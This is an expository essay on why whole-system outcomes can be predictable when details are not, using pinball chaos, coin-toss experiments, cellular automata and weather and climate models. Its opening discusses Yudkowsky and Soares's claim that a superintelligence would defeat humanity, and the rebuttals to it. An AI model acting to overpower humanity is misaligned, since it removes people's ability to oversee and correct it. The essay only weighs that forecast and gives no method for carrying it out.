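# Unpredictable Details, Predictable Outcomes: What Physics, Evolution and History Show About Forecasting Advanced AI

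## What it means to predict the whole but not the parts

Many systems are predictable as a whole even though their individual parts are not. Nobody can predict where one molecule of air will be a second from now, but a school student can work out how the pressure in a sealed tank of air changes when someone heats it. Scientists describe such systems at two levels. The micro-level consists of individual parts and events, such as molecules, mutations, battles or single inventions. A macro-level outcome is a feature of the whole system, such as a temperature, an average, a trend or a final state. Scientists get from the micro-level to the macro-level by coarse-graining, which means describing the system with fewer, broader variables and discarding the detail.

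Some of the boldest forecasts about advanced AI rest on this distinction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would defeat humanity in a conflict. They consider this an "easy call", but how it would win a "hard call". The book's introduction, which Quirk quotes at length in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, compares this to an ice cube in hot water. Computing where each molecule will end up is hopelessly hard, but the ice cube will almost certainly melt. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. The ice cube does show that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Whether the same is true of a technology without precedent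 depends on what makes some outcomes predictable, how precisely they can be predicted, and under what conditions.

### Chaos on a pinball table

The best-known obstacle to detailed prediction is chaos. A chaotic system is deterministic, meaning that a given state always leads to the same future, but tiny differences in its starting conditions grow exponentially. Because nobody ever knows the state exactly, detailed predictions fail after a limited time.

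Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a case simple enough to do by hand. Three disks of radius R sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle on a flat, frictionless board, a distance L apart at their nearest points. The ball moves at constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk, rebounding as light does from a mirror. Two balls launched along parallel lines a tiny distance db apart hit the curved surface of a disk at slightly different angles. If those angles differ by dθ, the balls' paths leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other. The balls must travel at least L before the next collision, by which time they are at least 2L·dθ apart. A ball aimed a distance b off centre strikes at an angle θ with b = R sin θ, so dθ is at least db/R, and each collision therefore multiplies the separation by at least 2L/R. For disks of 2 cm radius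 set 5 cm apart, that is a factor of at least 5.

Twelve such factors multiply to about 244 million, so an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the middle while the other missed it. The calculation also understates the difficulty of forecasting, because it leaves out any error in the ball's speed or direction at launch, as well as the slope and kicking bumpers of a real table.

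Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the mathematics, give the general formula:

prediction time ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate. An error grows roughly as e^(λt), so it becomes about 2.7 times larger in a time of 1/λ. A positive λ is the usual sign of chaos. On the pinball table, with time counted in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6. If the largest tolerable error is 2 cm, the error reaches that limit after just under twelve bounces.

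Better measurement extends predictions of a chaotic system only logarithmically. Someone who can locate a pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Making that measurement a million times more precise, down to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that this limit would apply even to a superintelligence. Heninger goes further and treats twelve bounces as an absolute ceiling, arguing that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That ceiling seems too low, because for a pinball of about 80 grams the principle allows roughly ten million times more precision. But the extra precision adds only about ten bounces, so the argument still holds with a slightly higher ceiling.

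The formula is rough for two reasons, and both matter outside pinball. The first is that λ is an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes a process in which the error grows by factors of 4 and 3, shrinks to a third, then grows by factors of 4 and 2. The error grows 32-fold over the five steps, which averages to a doubling per step, but a forecaster who knew the system well would do better at some steps than at others. The second is that the formula assumes errors are very small. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* points out that large errors generally grow at the pace of a system's largest and slowest motions, and λ may then have no bearing on how long a forecast stays accurate. A forecast can lose a system's fine detail in moments and still get its broad shape right for much longer.

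A pinball player can be predictable even when the ball is not. Heninger observes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the board. He takes this as evidence of a ceiling on skill. A reader of the LessWrong forum's copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that control usually means avoiding such situations. The objection seems right about scores, because the ceiling applies only to predicting the ball's path between the disks, and a good player wins without doing that.

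### Macro-predictability is not a product of chaos

In 1998 the philosopher Peter Smith came close to saying that chaos itself explains how disorder in the parts can go with order in the whole. His model case was a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified picture of a fluid heated from below. Whatever the starting values, the solution moves towards the same two-winged figure, which mathematicians call an attractor. We can predict this, but not where on the figure the solution will be at a given later time, because neighbouring paths along it separate. Smith held that this combination was what was new about chaos.

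Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, accepts that the Lorenz system is macro-predictable and micro-unpredictable in this sense, but argues that some chaotic systems lack this combination and some non-chaotic systems have it. Many chaotic systems have no attractor, and so lack the kind of large-scale order Smith had in mind. These include every chaotic system that preserves volume in its space of possible states, as idealised mechanical systems without friction do. Her example of a non-chaotic system with the combination is a flat plane containing a disc, where all motion outside the disc is drawn towards it and all motion inside goes round in circles. One can predict that a point will end up circling in or at the edge of the disc. But if points on neighbouring circles go round at slightly different rates, two points that start side by side gradually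 drift out of step, and a small initial error grows, though not exponentially, until it spoils any forecast of position.

So describing a war, an economy or the development of a technology as "chaotic" does not establish whether its outcome can be predicted.

Werndl defines chaos by mixing, in which any cluster of starting points eventually spreads through the available states like a drop of ink through a glass of water. Given enough time, knowing where the system started makes practically no difference to the probability that it is in some region. This is a severe form of unpredictability, but it also means that the long-run frequencies apply wherever the system started. A forecaster who knows those frequencies can use them without measuring anything.

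That last condition does not always hold. Heninger and Johnson say one can reliably predict the statistics of the motion in relatively simple chaotic systems, but they name two kinds of chaos where this fails. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into qualitatively different patterns of behaviour depending on where it began, so the starting point continues to matter. A forecaster who has seen only one pattern may not know that the others exist.

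### Four sources of a predictable outcome

Four mechanisms other than chaos account for most of the order, and a pinball table can illustrate them all.

No one can predict how long one ball will stay on the table, but the average over ten thousand balls will barely change from one day to the next. Similarly, Sornette and Osorio (2010) point out in *Prediction* that each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, while the ideal gas law describes the air as a whole very well. The errors cancel as long as they are not all in the same direction.

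An **equilibrium** is a condition to which a system returns after a disturbance. The ice cube and the hot water, for example, are moving toward an equilibrium in which they have the same temperature. An **absorbing state** is one that a system can enter but not leave, such as the drain at the bottom of the pinball table, where every ball ends up whatever route it takes.

The clearest example is a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. In each minute it lasts, it has an even chance of decaying, however long it has already survived. The chance that it survives an hour is one half multiplied by itself sixty times, 2⁻⁶⁰, or less than one in a billion billion. Physics offers no way to predict exactly when the atom will decay, yet we can predict that it will do so within the hour with a certainty that few other forecasts can match. On the standard view, decay is random rather than deterministic,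 so the unpredictability does not come from chaos.

This holds only if the state cannot be left once entered and the chance of entering it does not shrink too quickly. A constant risk means the event will happen sooner or later, but a shrinking risk may not. If the atom's chance of decaying were a half in the first minute, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on, each applying if it had not already decayed, it could decay in any minute but would have about a 29 per cent chance of never doing so.

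**A strong outside force** can make the overall outcome predictable even when the details are not. A real pinball table slopes, so gravity pulls every ball downwards, and one can predict the general direction of travel without following each bounce. Similarly, one can predict that summer will be warmer than winter without knowing the weather on any particular day. These forecasts hold only as long as the force does, and tilting the table the other way would reverse the pinball forecast, so the forecaster also has to predict the force.

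A large, lasting advantage for one competitor can make the overall result predictable even when the individual contests are not. Suppose two people play many games of pinball, and the better player has a 55 per cent chance of winning each one. A forecast of a single game is hardly better than a coin toss, but the better player will win a match of 101 games about 84 per cent of the time, and a match of 1,001 games more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This arithmetic assumes that the games are independent and that the advantage lasts. If the weaker player learns quickly, or if one early game decides everything, a small advantage is little help in predicting the winner, and a reliable forecast requires a large one.

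Real cases often combine these mechanisms. The ice cube melts because its surroundings are warm and an equilibrium exists, and it melts smoothly because it contains an enormous number of molecules. Knowing which mechanisms a given forecast relies on is still useful, because they break down in different circumstances.

A forecast can also be safe because it covers nearly every possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares's other example, a lottery ticket that will not win, is of this kind. In a draw of six numbers from 49 there are 13,983,816 possible combinations, and "this ticket will not win the jackpot" is true of all but one of them. The forecaster has grouped almost all the combinations into one outcome, and no force pushes the draw towards it. Counting combinations works for a lottery because they are all equally likely. When nobody knows how likely the possibilities are, counting them proves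 little, since the same future can easily be described as one outcome or as a thousand.

### What exactly is the forecast?

People who say they can predict an outcome may mean that they know any of four things: that something will happen, what form it will take, when it will happen, or how probable it is. They can often know some of these without knowing the others. Physicists can say that a radioactive atom will decay, and how likely it is to decay by any given minute, but not when it will. Football fans can know months ahead which day a tournament will produce a champion, but not who the champion will be. A pinball player can be sure of losing the ball eventually without knowing whether it will go down the middle or off to one side.

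Success with one kind of claim is therefore no evidence of success with another. A forecaster who correctly predicted an event but got the date wrong by thirty years has shown real insight, yet would still be a poor guide for anyone who has to act by a deadline.

The probability is the hardest of the four to check. The usual standard is calibration, which, according to an explanation published by the Future of Life Institute, means that about ninety of every hundred things someone predicts with 90 per cent confidence should come true. A weather service can pass or fail this test within a year, but a forecast of a single unrepeatable event can't, so its probability has to come from either a mechanism that people understand well or a reference class, a set of past cases in which they can count how often the outcome occurred.

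Either source can be wrong, and at extreme probabilities the chance of such an error matters more than anything else. The figure of 2⁻⁶⁰, for example, assumes that the atom has a one-minute half-life. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone in the laboratory mislabelled the sample and the atom is stable, then the chance of finding it intact after an hour is about one in a million, roughly a trillion times greater than the physics alone suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that easy calls can fail. Quirk notes their example of Vesna Vulović, who survived a plane crash in 1972 even though her death would have been an easy call.

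## Coins, gases and cellular automata

A wheel of fortune with equal red and black sections stops on red about half the time, whoever spins it. The wheel is effectively deterministic. Its starting speed determines where it stops, and a slightly faster spin would often have given the other colour. Mathematicians explain the steady frequency by the method of arbitrary functions, which Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré developed in the late nineteenth century. *Probability Out Of Determinism*, by the philosopher Strevens, follows the version that Eberhard Hopf published in 1934.

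### Thin bands of starting speed

Suppose a wheel with twenty sections, alternately red and black, slows down under steady friction. The number of turns it makes grows with the square of its starting speed. On a spin of ten turns, one section is half a per cent of the distance, so changing the starting speed by a quarter of a per cent brings the next colour under the pointer. The possible starting speeds therefore form thin bands that lead alternately to red and black.

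Nobody can repeat a spin that exactly by hand. Suppose a player's spins follow a bell curve with an average of ten turns, and about two-thirds of them fall between nine and eleven. That range contains forty bands, each 0.05 turns wide, and half of them are red. Because the curve is smooth, each red band is almost exactly as likely as the black band beside it, so the two colours are nearly equally likely overall. For any distribution with a single peak, the chance of red can differ from one half by at most the width of a band times the height of the peak. The peak here is about 0.4 per turn, so the limit is two percentage points. The real difference is far smaller, because a slight excess of red on one side of the peak cancels a slight excess of black on the other.

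A stronger player, whose spins average fifteen turns, has a quite different distribution of speeds but gets the same frequency of red, which is why the functions in the method's name are "arbitrary". But the functions must be smooth on the scale of a band. A machine that could repeat its speed to within a hundredth of a per cent would stop on the same colour almost every time. A small child who can push the wheel only a quarter of a turn spreads the results over just five sections, so the frequency of red will depend on the child.

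Strevens calls a process microconstant if every small, but not too small, range of starting conditions contains the same proportion that lead to a given outcome. He calls that proportion the strike ratio. For red on this wheel it is one half, and it would be one third if a third of the sections were red and spread evenly among the black. Microconstancy does not require chaos in the strict sense, since an error in the wheel's speed shifts its final position proportionally, not exponentially. Filomeno, in *Stable regularities without governing laws?*, also requires only that small differences become large.

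Strevens concedes that the method yields probabilities only by assuming something about how the starting speeds vary. But it assumes very little, and he thinks facts about how often various speeds actually occur can supply that assumption.

He also offers a test for forecasts based on past frequencies. A frequency supports a forecast only if whatever produced it would produce it again. If someone had spun the wheel another 500 times, or a minute later, the share of red would still have been about half. But imagine a country that has had 200 presidents, 20 of them called James. Nobody should expect another long run of elections to produce 10 per cent Jameses, because no process was keeping the figure there.

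### What 350,757 coin tosses showed

A tossed coin works much like the wheel. If it turns twenty times a second and stays in the air for half a second, it makes ten full turns. Spinning it 5 per cent faster adds half a turn and reverses the result. The bands that give heads and tails are narrow compared with the variation between tosses, so the standard physical model predicts heads half the time.

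In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery refined that model. People rarely flip a coin perfectly end over end, so the axis of its spin usually wobbles. The three showed that any wobble makes the coin spend more of its flight with the starting side facing up. The bands that return the coin to its starting side are therefore slightly wider than the others. From high-speed film of 27 flips, the researchers estimated that a coin should land on the side it started from about 51 per cent of the time.

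Most earlier long coin-tossing experiments could not be used to check this, because the tossers did not record which side started up. John Kerrich, for example, got 5,067 heads from 10,000 tosses in the 1940s but left no record of the starting sides. For *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 350,757 new tosses by 48 people, using coins of 44 different currencies and denominations. Each person began a run of about a hundred tosses with a randomly chosen side up, caught the coin in the hand, wrote down the result and started the next toss with whichever side had landed up. The team filmed the sessions, which lasted up to twelve hours.

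The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent. That is about 2,700 more than half, whereas the count for independent fair tosses would typically be within about 300 of half. Heads came up 50.0 per cent of the time, with no sign that the coins differed from one another. Even odds are therefore an excellent forecast when the starting side is random, but slightly wrong for anyone who can see the coin before the toss. František Bartoš told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that someone who knew the starting side and bet a dollar on each of 1,000 tosses would win about 19 dollars on average. Based on the raw share of 50.8 per cent, the average gain would be closer to 15 dollars.

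The same-side figure is also less stable than the heads figure. Individual results ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent, and leaving out the four people above 53 per cent lowers the overall figure to 50.6. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the same-side rate began at about 51.5 per cent and fell with practice, and that the bias might almost vanish after 10,000 tosses. Perhaps people learn to flip with less wobble, though the researchers could not rule out tiredness or wandering attention. The tossers knew the hypothesis, so deliberate manipulation cannot be excluded entirely, but it seems unlikely given the films and the close match with a figure published eighteen years earlier. The physics fixed the frequency of heads for everyone, while the frequency of same-side landings depended on people's tossing habits, which can change.

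### From one wheel to a whole system

In *Bigger than Chaos* (2003), Strevens applied the mathematics used for a single wheel to systems with many interacting parts, such as gases and populations of animals. The basic step is to add up the chances for the individual parts to get a simple law for the whole. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates this in *Notes on Strevens, Bigger than Chaos*. If each rabbit in a wood has a 5 per cent chance of dying within a month, no rabbits are born, and the deaths are independent of one another, then a large population will shrink by about 5 per cent a month.

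That example looks suspicious because a rabbit's chance of dying surely depends on details such as how close it is to a hungry fox. The deaths also don't seem independent, since a fox that has just eaten one rabbit is less likely to chase the next.

Strevens's answer to the first problem is microconstancy. Rabbits and foxes wander so erratically that, over a month, nearly any smooth spread of starting positions gives the same death rate, just as nearly any smooth spread of speeds gives the same share of red. For the second problem, he draws on another result of Hopf's. If one person spins two wheels at once and gets tired, both wheels slow down together. Their speeds are then strongly correlated, but the colours are still independent unless the speeds match to within a fraction of a band. Strevens showed that outcomes can stay independent even when the parts interfere with each other directly.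 For example, two coins that collide in mid-air can still give each of the four possible results about a quarter of the time.

Filomeno (2014), in *Recensione di Strevens, Bigger than chaos*, lists weather, economics, linguistics and social statistics among the fields in which Strevens hoped to apply this approach. It would explain facts such as the steadiness of national suicide and marriage rates. According to Filomeno, Charlotte Werndl's 2010 review found some of the book's proofs incomplete and suggested that these gaps undermine its main arguments, or at least the wide application that Strevens promises. Filomeno accepts that there are gaps but regards the book as a research programme, in which someone still has to check case by case that the parts are independent and microconstant. He also notes that particular arrangements of rabbits and predators will be exceptions to the law, and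 that Strevens discusses them.

Schwarz objects that the derivations remain sketchy, especially for the rabbits. He doubts that more work would complete them, because no precise laws govern what a rabbit does next and no wood is isolated from the rest of the world. He also complains that Strevens takes the probabilities of starting conditions as given without saying what they are, a question that *Probability Out Of Determinism* later took up. Strevens himself wrote in *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?* that the approach handles tangled interactions by making an assumption that appears to be false of the systems in question.

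Schwarz keeps the mathematics but assumes only that the starting conditions are irregular on a fine scale and would stay irregular if circumstances changed somewhat. A forecaster then does not need to know any true probabilities. This version seems better for practical use, since people can at least look for signs that the assumption is false. The assumption is plausible for the positions of ten thousand rabbits, but much less so for the decisions of five generals who have read the same intelligence report.

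### Why a gas has a steady pressure

If the parts are independent, it is easy to calculate how much the whole will fluctuate. Suppose each of N parts contributes m on average, with variance s² (the average squared distance from m). Variances of independent quantities add, so the total has variance Ns² and typically differs from its expected value, Nm, by about s√N. The relative fluctuation is therefore (s/m)/√N, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many parts.

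A gas exerts pressure through the combined push of its molecules hitting the walls of its container. In ordinary air, roughly 3 × 10²³ molecules hit each square centimetre every second. Even in a thousandth of a second there are about 3 × 10²⁰ hits, and their combined push varies randomly by less than one part in ten billion, which is too little for any ordinary gauge to register. But a cube of air a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre across contains only about 25 molecules at a time, and that number typically varies by 20 per cent.

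### When the parts move together

The 1/√N law fails if the parts share even a slight tendency to err in the same direction. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds ρs² to the variance of the total, which becomes Ns²(1 + (N − 1)ρ). The average is then only as steady as the average of a smaller number of independent parts:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

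For any positive ρ, this never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N becomes. With a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice in a dataset, the limit is 100. The table gives the typical error in the share of heads, in percentage points, for fair tosses with and without that correlation.

| Number of tosses | Typical error if independent | Effective number if ρ = 0.01 | Typical error if ρ = 0.01 |
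|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 16.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 91 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 99 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 |

A bag containing two bent coins shows how a shared cause limits the precision gained by averaging. One coin lands heads 55 per cent of the time and the other 45 per cent. Someone draws one at random, without knowing which, and tosses it a million times. Before the draw, the chance of heads on any toss is one half, and any two tosses have a correlation of 0.01. But the final share of heads will be very close to either 55 or 45 per cent, and almost never close to 50. Averaging the tosses removes nearly all the variation except that caused by the draw, which affected every toss. A forecaster who knew which coin had been drawn could predict the share to within a fraction of a percentage point, so in such cases studying the shared cause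 improves a forecast more than averaging over more parts.

The limit applies when the correlation extends across the whole system. If each molecule influenced only its near neighbours, the average correlation over all pairs would fall as the gas grew, and the effective number would keep rising in proportion to N. But a gust of wind pushes every molecule the same way, so its effect on a wall does not shrink as molecules are added.

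The coin-tossing experiment contains a real example, because tosses by the same person share that person's wobble. Bartoš and colleagues estimated that people's true same-side rates vary with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.001 between two tosses by one person. After about a thousand tosses, more tosses by the same person add little to what is known about people in general. When the researchers treated all the tosses as independent, their 95 per cent interval for the bias ran from 50.6 to 50.9 per cent. When they let people differ, it ran from 50.5 to 51.5 per cent, about three times as wide. For estimating how an average person tosses a coin, the 350,757 tosses gave only as much information as about 40,000 independent ones.

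### Systems with no short cut

In some systems, the parts follow strict rules and influence one another at every step, so there is no obvious reason for their effects to average out. Stephen Wolfram argued that many of these systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can reach the answer substantially faster than the system does. Finding such a system's state after a million steps requires working through all of them. He suggested that this is why complex systems are so hard to model.

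In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether the same is true of someone who wants only the broad picture. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour in steps. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

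They grouped the cells into blocks of N and gave each block a single new colour, discarding some of the detail. They then looked for a rule that the blocks themselves obey. For every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then simplifying had to give exactly the same row as simplifying first and running the new rule for one step. They tried every way of reducing blocks of up to four cells to two colours, which meant 65,534 possibilities for blocks of four. They also used a second search that merged as few patterns as possible.

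They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. But if its cells are grouped in threes, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which solid black regions shrink steadily from their edges. The effects of changing one cell in the original row can spread without limit through the fine pattern and leave the coarse one unchanged. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* also describes their success with rule 184, a toy model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs gives a simpler model with three states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

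Rule 110 is the most striking case. It can carry out any computation that a computer can, and it is the only one of the 256 rules that mathematicians have proved to be irreducible in Israeli and Goldenfeld's sense. They nevertheless reduced it to rule 0, in which every cell turns white after one step and stays white. They could do this because rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white. They coloured each block of five cells black if it had that sequence and white otherwise, so every block is white from the first step onwards. This prediction about an irreducible system is correct for ever, but it is safe in the same way as predicting that a lottery ticket will lose, because it rules out only one pattern.

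They did better with a fourteen-colour automaton that can also imitate any other. It reduces to a four-colour version that tracks three kinds of lasting structure, although its rule was partly unspecified and they had to complete it, which they did by leaving the cell unchanged in the missing cases.

A system can be successfully coarse-grained and still be unpredictable, because the coarse rule may be as complicated as the original, and some rules reduce only to themselves. Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to coarse-grain sixteen rules, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They suspect that these rules need larger blocks and more computing power, but don't know whether a coarse version exists. A rule for large blocks comes entirely from the short rule for single cells, so it contains little information for its size, and they think this leaves regularities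 to exploit. In tests on thousands of randomly generated rules, the success rate approached 100 per cent as the information content fell relative to the size of the rule. They regard this as strong evidence but have no proof. All of these automata also follow known rules without any noise, which is seldom true of the real systems that people try to forecast.

These experiments show that an irreducible system can have predictable features, though the result for rule 110 shows that those features may be of very little use. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, goes further than the experiments do, citing them against Wolfram and concluding that irreducibility "reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables". Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves conclude that an observer has some choice of coarse description, but only among those that the system's rules allow. For someone who wants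 to know about traffic jams, rule 184 happens to allow a description in terms of jams.

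## Weather and climate

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz distinguished two kinds of predictability in weather and climate. The first is predicting how the atmosphere will develop from its present state, which is possible no more than a few weeks ahead. The second, which climate projections depend on, is predicting how the statistics of the weather will respond when something outside the atmosphere changes, such as the sunlight reaching it or the amount of greenhouse gas people add to it.

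### Why weather forecasts run out

In Lorenz's three equations of 1963, as on the pinball table, each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by about the same amount of time, so forecasters could predict as far ahead as they liked if they measured precisely enough. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* points out that these equations cannot show a stricter limit on prediction, because they do not describe how flows of different sizes affect one another.

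Lorenz dealt with flows of many sizes in 1969. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread upwards in scale, from clouds to storms to whole weather systems. Suppose an error in eddies of one size takes a certain time to spoil the forecast for eddies twice as large. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz emphasised, that time shrinks by a factor of about 1.6 whenever the eddies halve in size. If the last step takes five days, the one before it takes 3.1 days, then 2.0, then 1.25, and so on. Even an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest ones after

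5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The last four steps already account for 11.4 of those days. Perfect measurement of everything smaller would add only about two more.

The total is finite only because the steps get shorter. If they all took five days, better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the 1969 model is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with a distribution of energy that does not fit it well. In the real atmosphere, energy is distributed as Lorenz assumed only at scales below about 400 km. At larger scales, energy falls off more steeply with decreasing size, and the same arithmetic gives steps of equal length. A hard limit therefore depends on small-scale errors reaching the large weather systems.

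The two-week figure predates Lorenz's 1969 paper. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in an early global model doubled every five days, so three doublings, an eightfold increase, took about two weeks. Lorenz (1975) reported that later global models generally gave doubling times of two to four days, and that growth slows as errors become large, until the forecast is no better than a realistic weather map picked at random. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes an objection, made in a recollection, that the limit has no reason to be a fixed number, since it should vary with the region, height and type of weather. Modern simulations support this, with errors levelling off at about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

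In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) measured how far better data could extend weather forecasts. They ran a physics-based model called ICON several times from almost identical starting states and timed how long the runs took to drift apart by a set amount. Reducing the starting differences to a tenth of today's measurement uncertainty steadily lengthened the forecast. Further reductions helped less and less, and the forecast range levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Tiny differences grow fastest where there are storms and heavy rain, and they can completely rearrange the clouds within 6 to 12 hours.

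Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* reports a very different estimate from Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth. They estimate that useful forecasts could extend to 129 days at most, which is how long sunlight takes to replace all the energy in the atmosphere. Forecasts could still fail long before then for the reasons Lorenz gave.

### Tests with machine-learning models

Neural networks that learn from past weather now rival the best physics-based forecasts with a small fraction of the computation. Most train on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physics-based model. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) found that such networks do well up to about 15 days but often become unstable in longer runs.

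Vonich and Hakim used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to look for starting states that would give good forecasts well beyond two weeks. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and repeated the process. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. In 61 cases optimised over 32 days, the forecasts had practically useful skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill at 33. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Vonich and Hakim suggested that the atmosphere is at least this predictable at large scales, and that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly.

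Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. It also adjusts millions of numbers, so it may compensate for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting the starting state. When the two researchers gave the same starting states to Huawei's Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

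Their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthened this doubt. Across 36 starting dates, adjusting only GraphCast itself cut the ten-day error by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for adjusting only the starting state and 80 per cent for adjusting both. A separate adjustment to the network for each day of the forecast cut it by 87 per cent. In another test, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both networks. These changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent, compared with 79 per cent without the restriction.

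Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result reveals a longer limit to predictability in the atmosphere itself. Their caution seems right. They have shown that GraphCast can be corrected in hindsight to follow a month of real weather, but two quite different corrections fit almost equally well over ten days, so a good fit is not enough to tell which correction is true.

Researchers also disagree about whether these networks represent error growth correctly. Selz and Craig tested six of them with starting differences a thousandth the size of today's uncertainty. The forecast range of Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger network, kept growing without limit as the starting differences shrank. Some others showed signs of a limit, but it came from numerical noise, which in two cases disappeared when the researchers used a different type of processor. Selz and Craig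 regard the lack of a real limit as a failure to simulate the atmosphere, while Vonich and Hakim think it could mean that small-scale errors matter less than meteorologists have supposed.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing error growth to coarse-graining in the training data. They trained twelve identically designed networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but lacked the rapid error growth. A network trained on the full data reproduced that growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with one-day steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, where errors grew much faster. The researchers argue that networks can learn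 the average effect of small-scale motions without inheriting their errors. They consider this an advantage for forecasting large-scale weather but a defect for studying the atmosphere's physics.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four newer networks that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread to larger scales as expected. At scales of about 400 km, one network, NeuralGCM, began with unusually small differences between its forecasts, and these did not grow rapidly, as they should have. The other three began with differences close to their maximum, so the test provides little evidence about how their smallest errors grow. Chen's team and Selz and Craig both started their runs from 26 June 2021, so the two studies are less independent than they look.

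Researchers cannot rule out the limit using a network that lacks the process thought to cause it. But the evidence for the limit also comes largely from simulations, since nobody can run the real atmosphere twice. Two to three weeks remains the best-supported estimate of how far ahead day-to-day weather can be predicted, and none of these experiments produced a genuine forecast beyond that.

### Why added greenhouse gas has a predictable effect

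Earth gains nearly all its energy from sunlight and loses nearly all of it by radiating heat to space. Storms and winds move heat around the planet, but they cannot change the total amount unless they alter one of those two flows, so scientists can estimate the average temperature without predicting the weather.

Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. A body that radiates the same amount has a temperature of about −18 °C. Earth's surface is about 33 degrees warmer than that because greenhouse gases absorb the heat it gives off, so much of the heat that escapes to space comes from higher, colder air. Adding carbon dioxide raises the height from which heat escapes. The air there is colder and radiates less, so Earth takes in more energy than it loses until it has warmed enough to restore the balance.

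The initial change in the energy balance is the radiative forcing, F. If each degree of warming increases the heat lost to space by α watts per square metre, then after a warming of ΔT the remaining imbalance is

N = F − αΔT

Warming stops when N reaches zero, at ΔT = F/α. Doubling carbon dioxide gives a forcing of about 3.9 watts per square metre. If nothing except temperature changed, α would be about 3.2 and the planet would warm by 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Both effects reduce α, and if it is 1.3, the warming is 3 °C.

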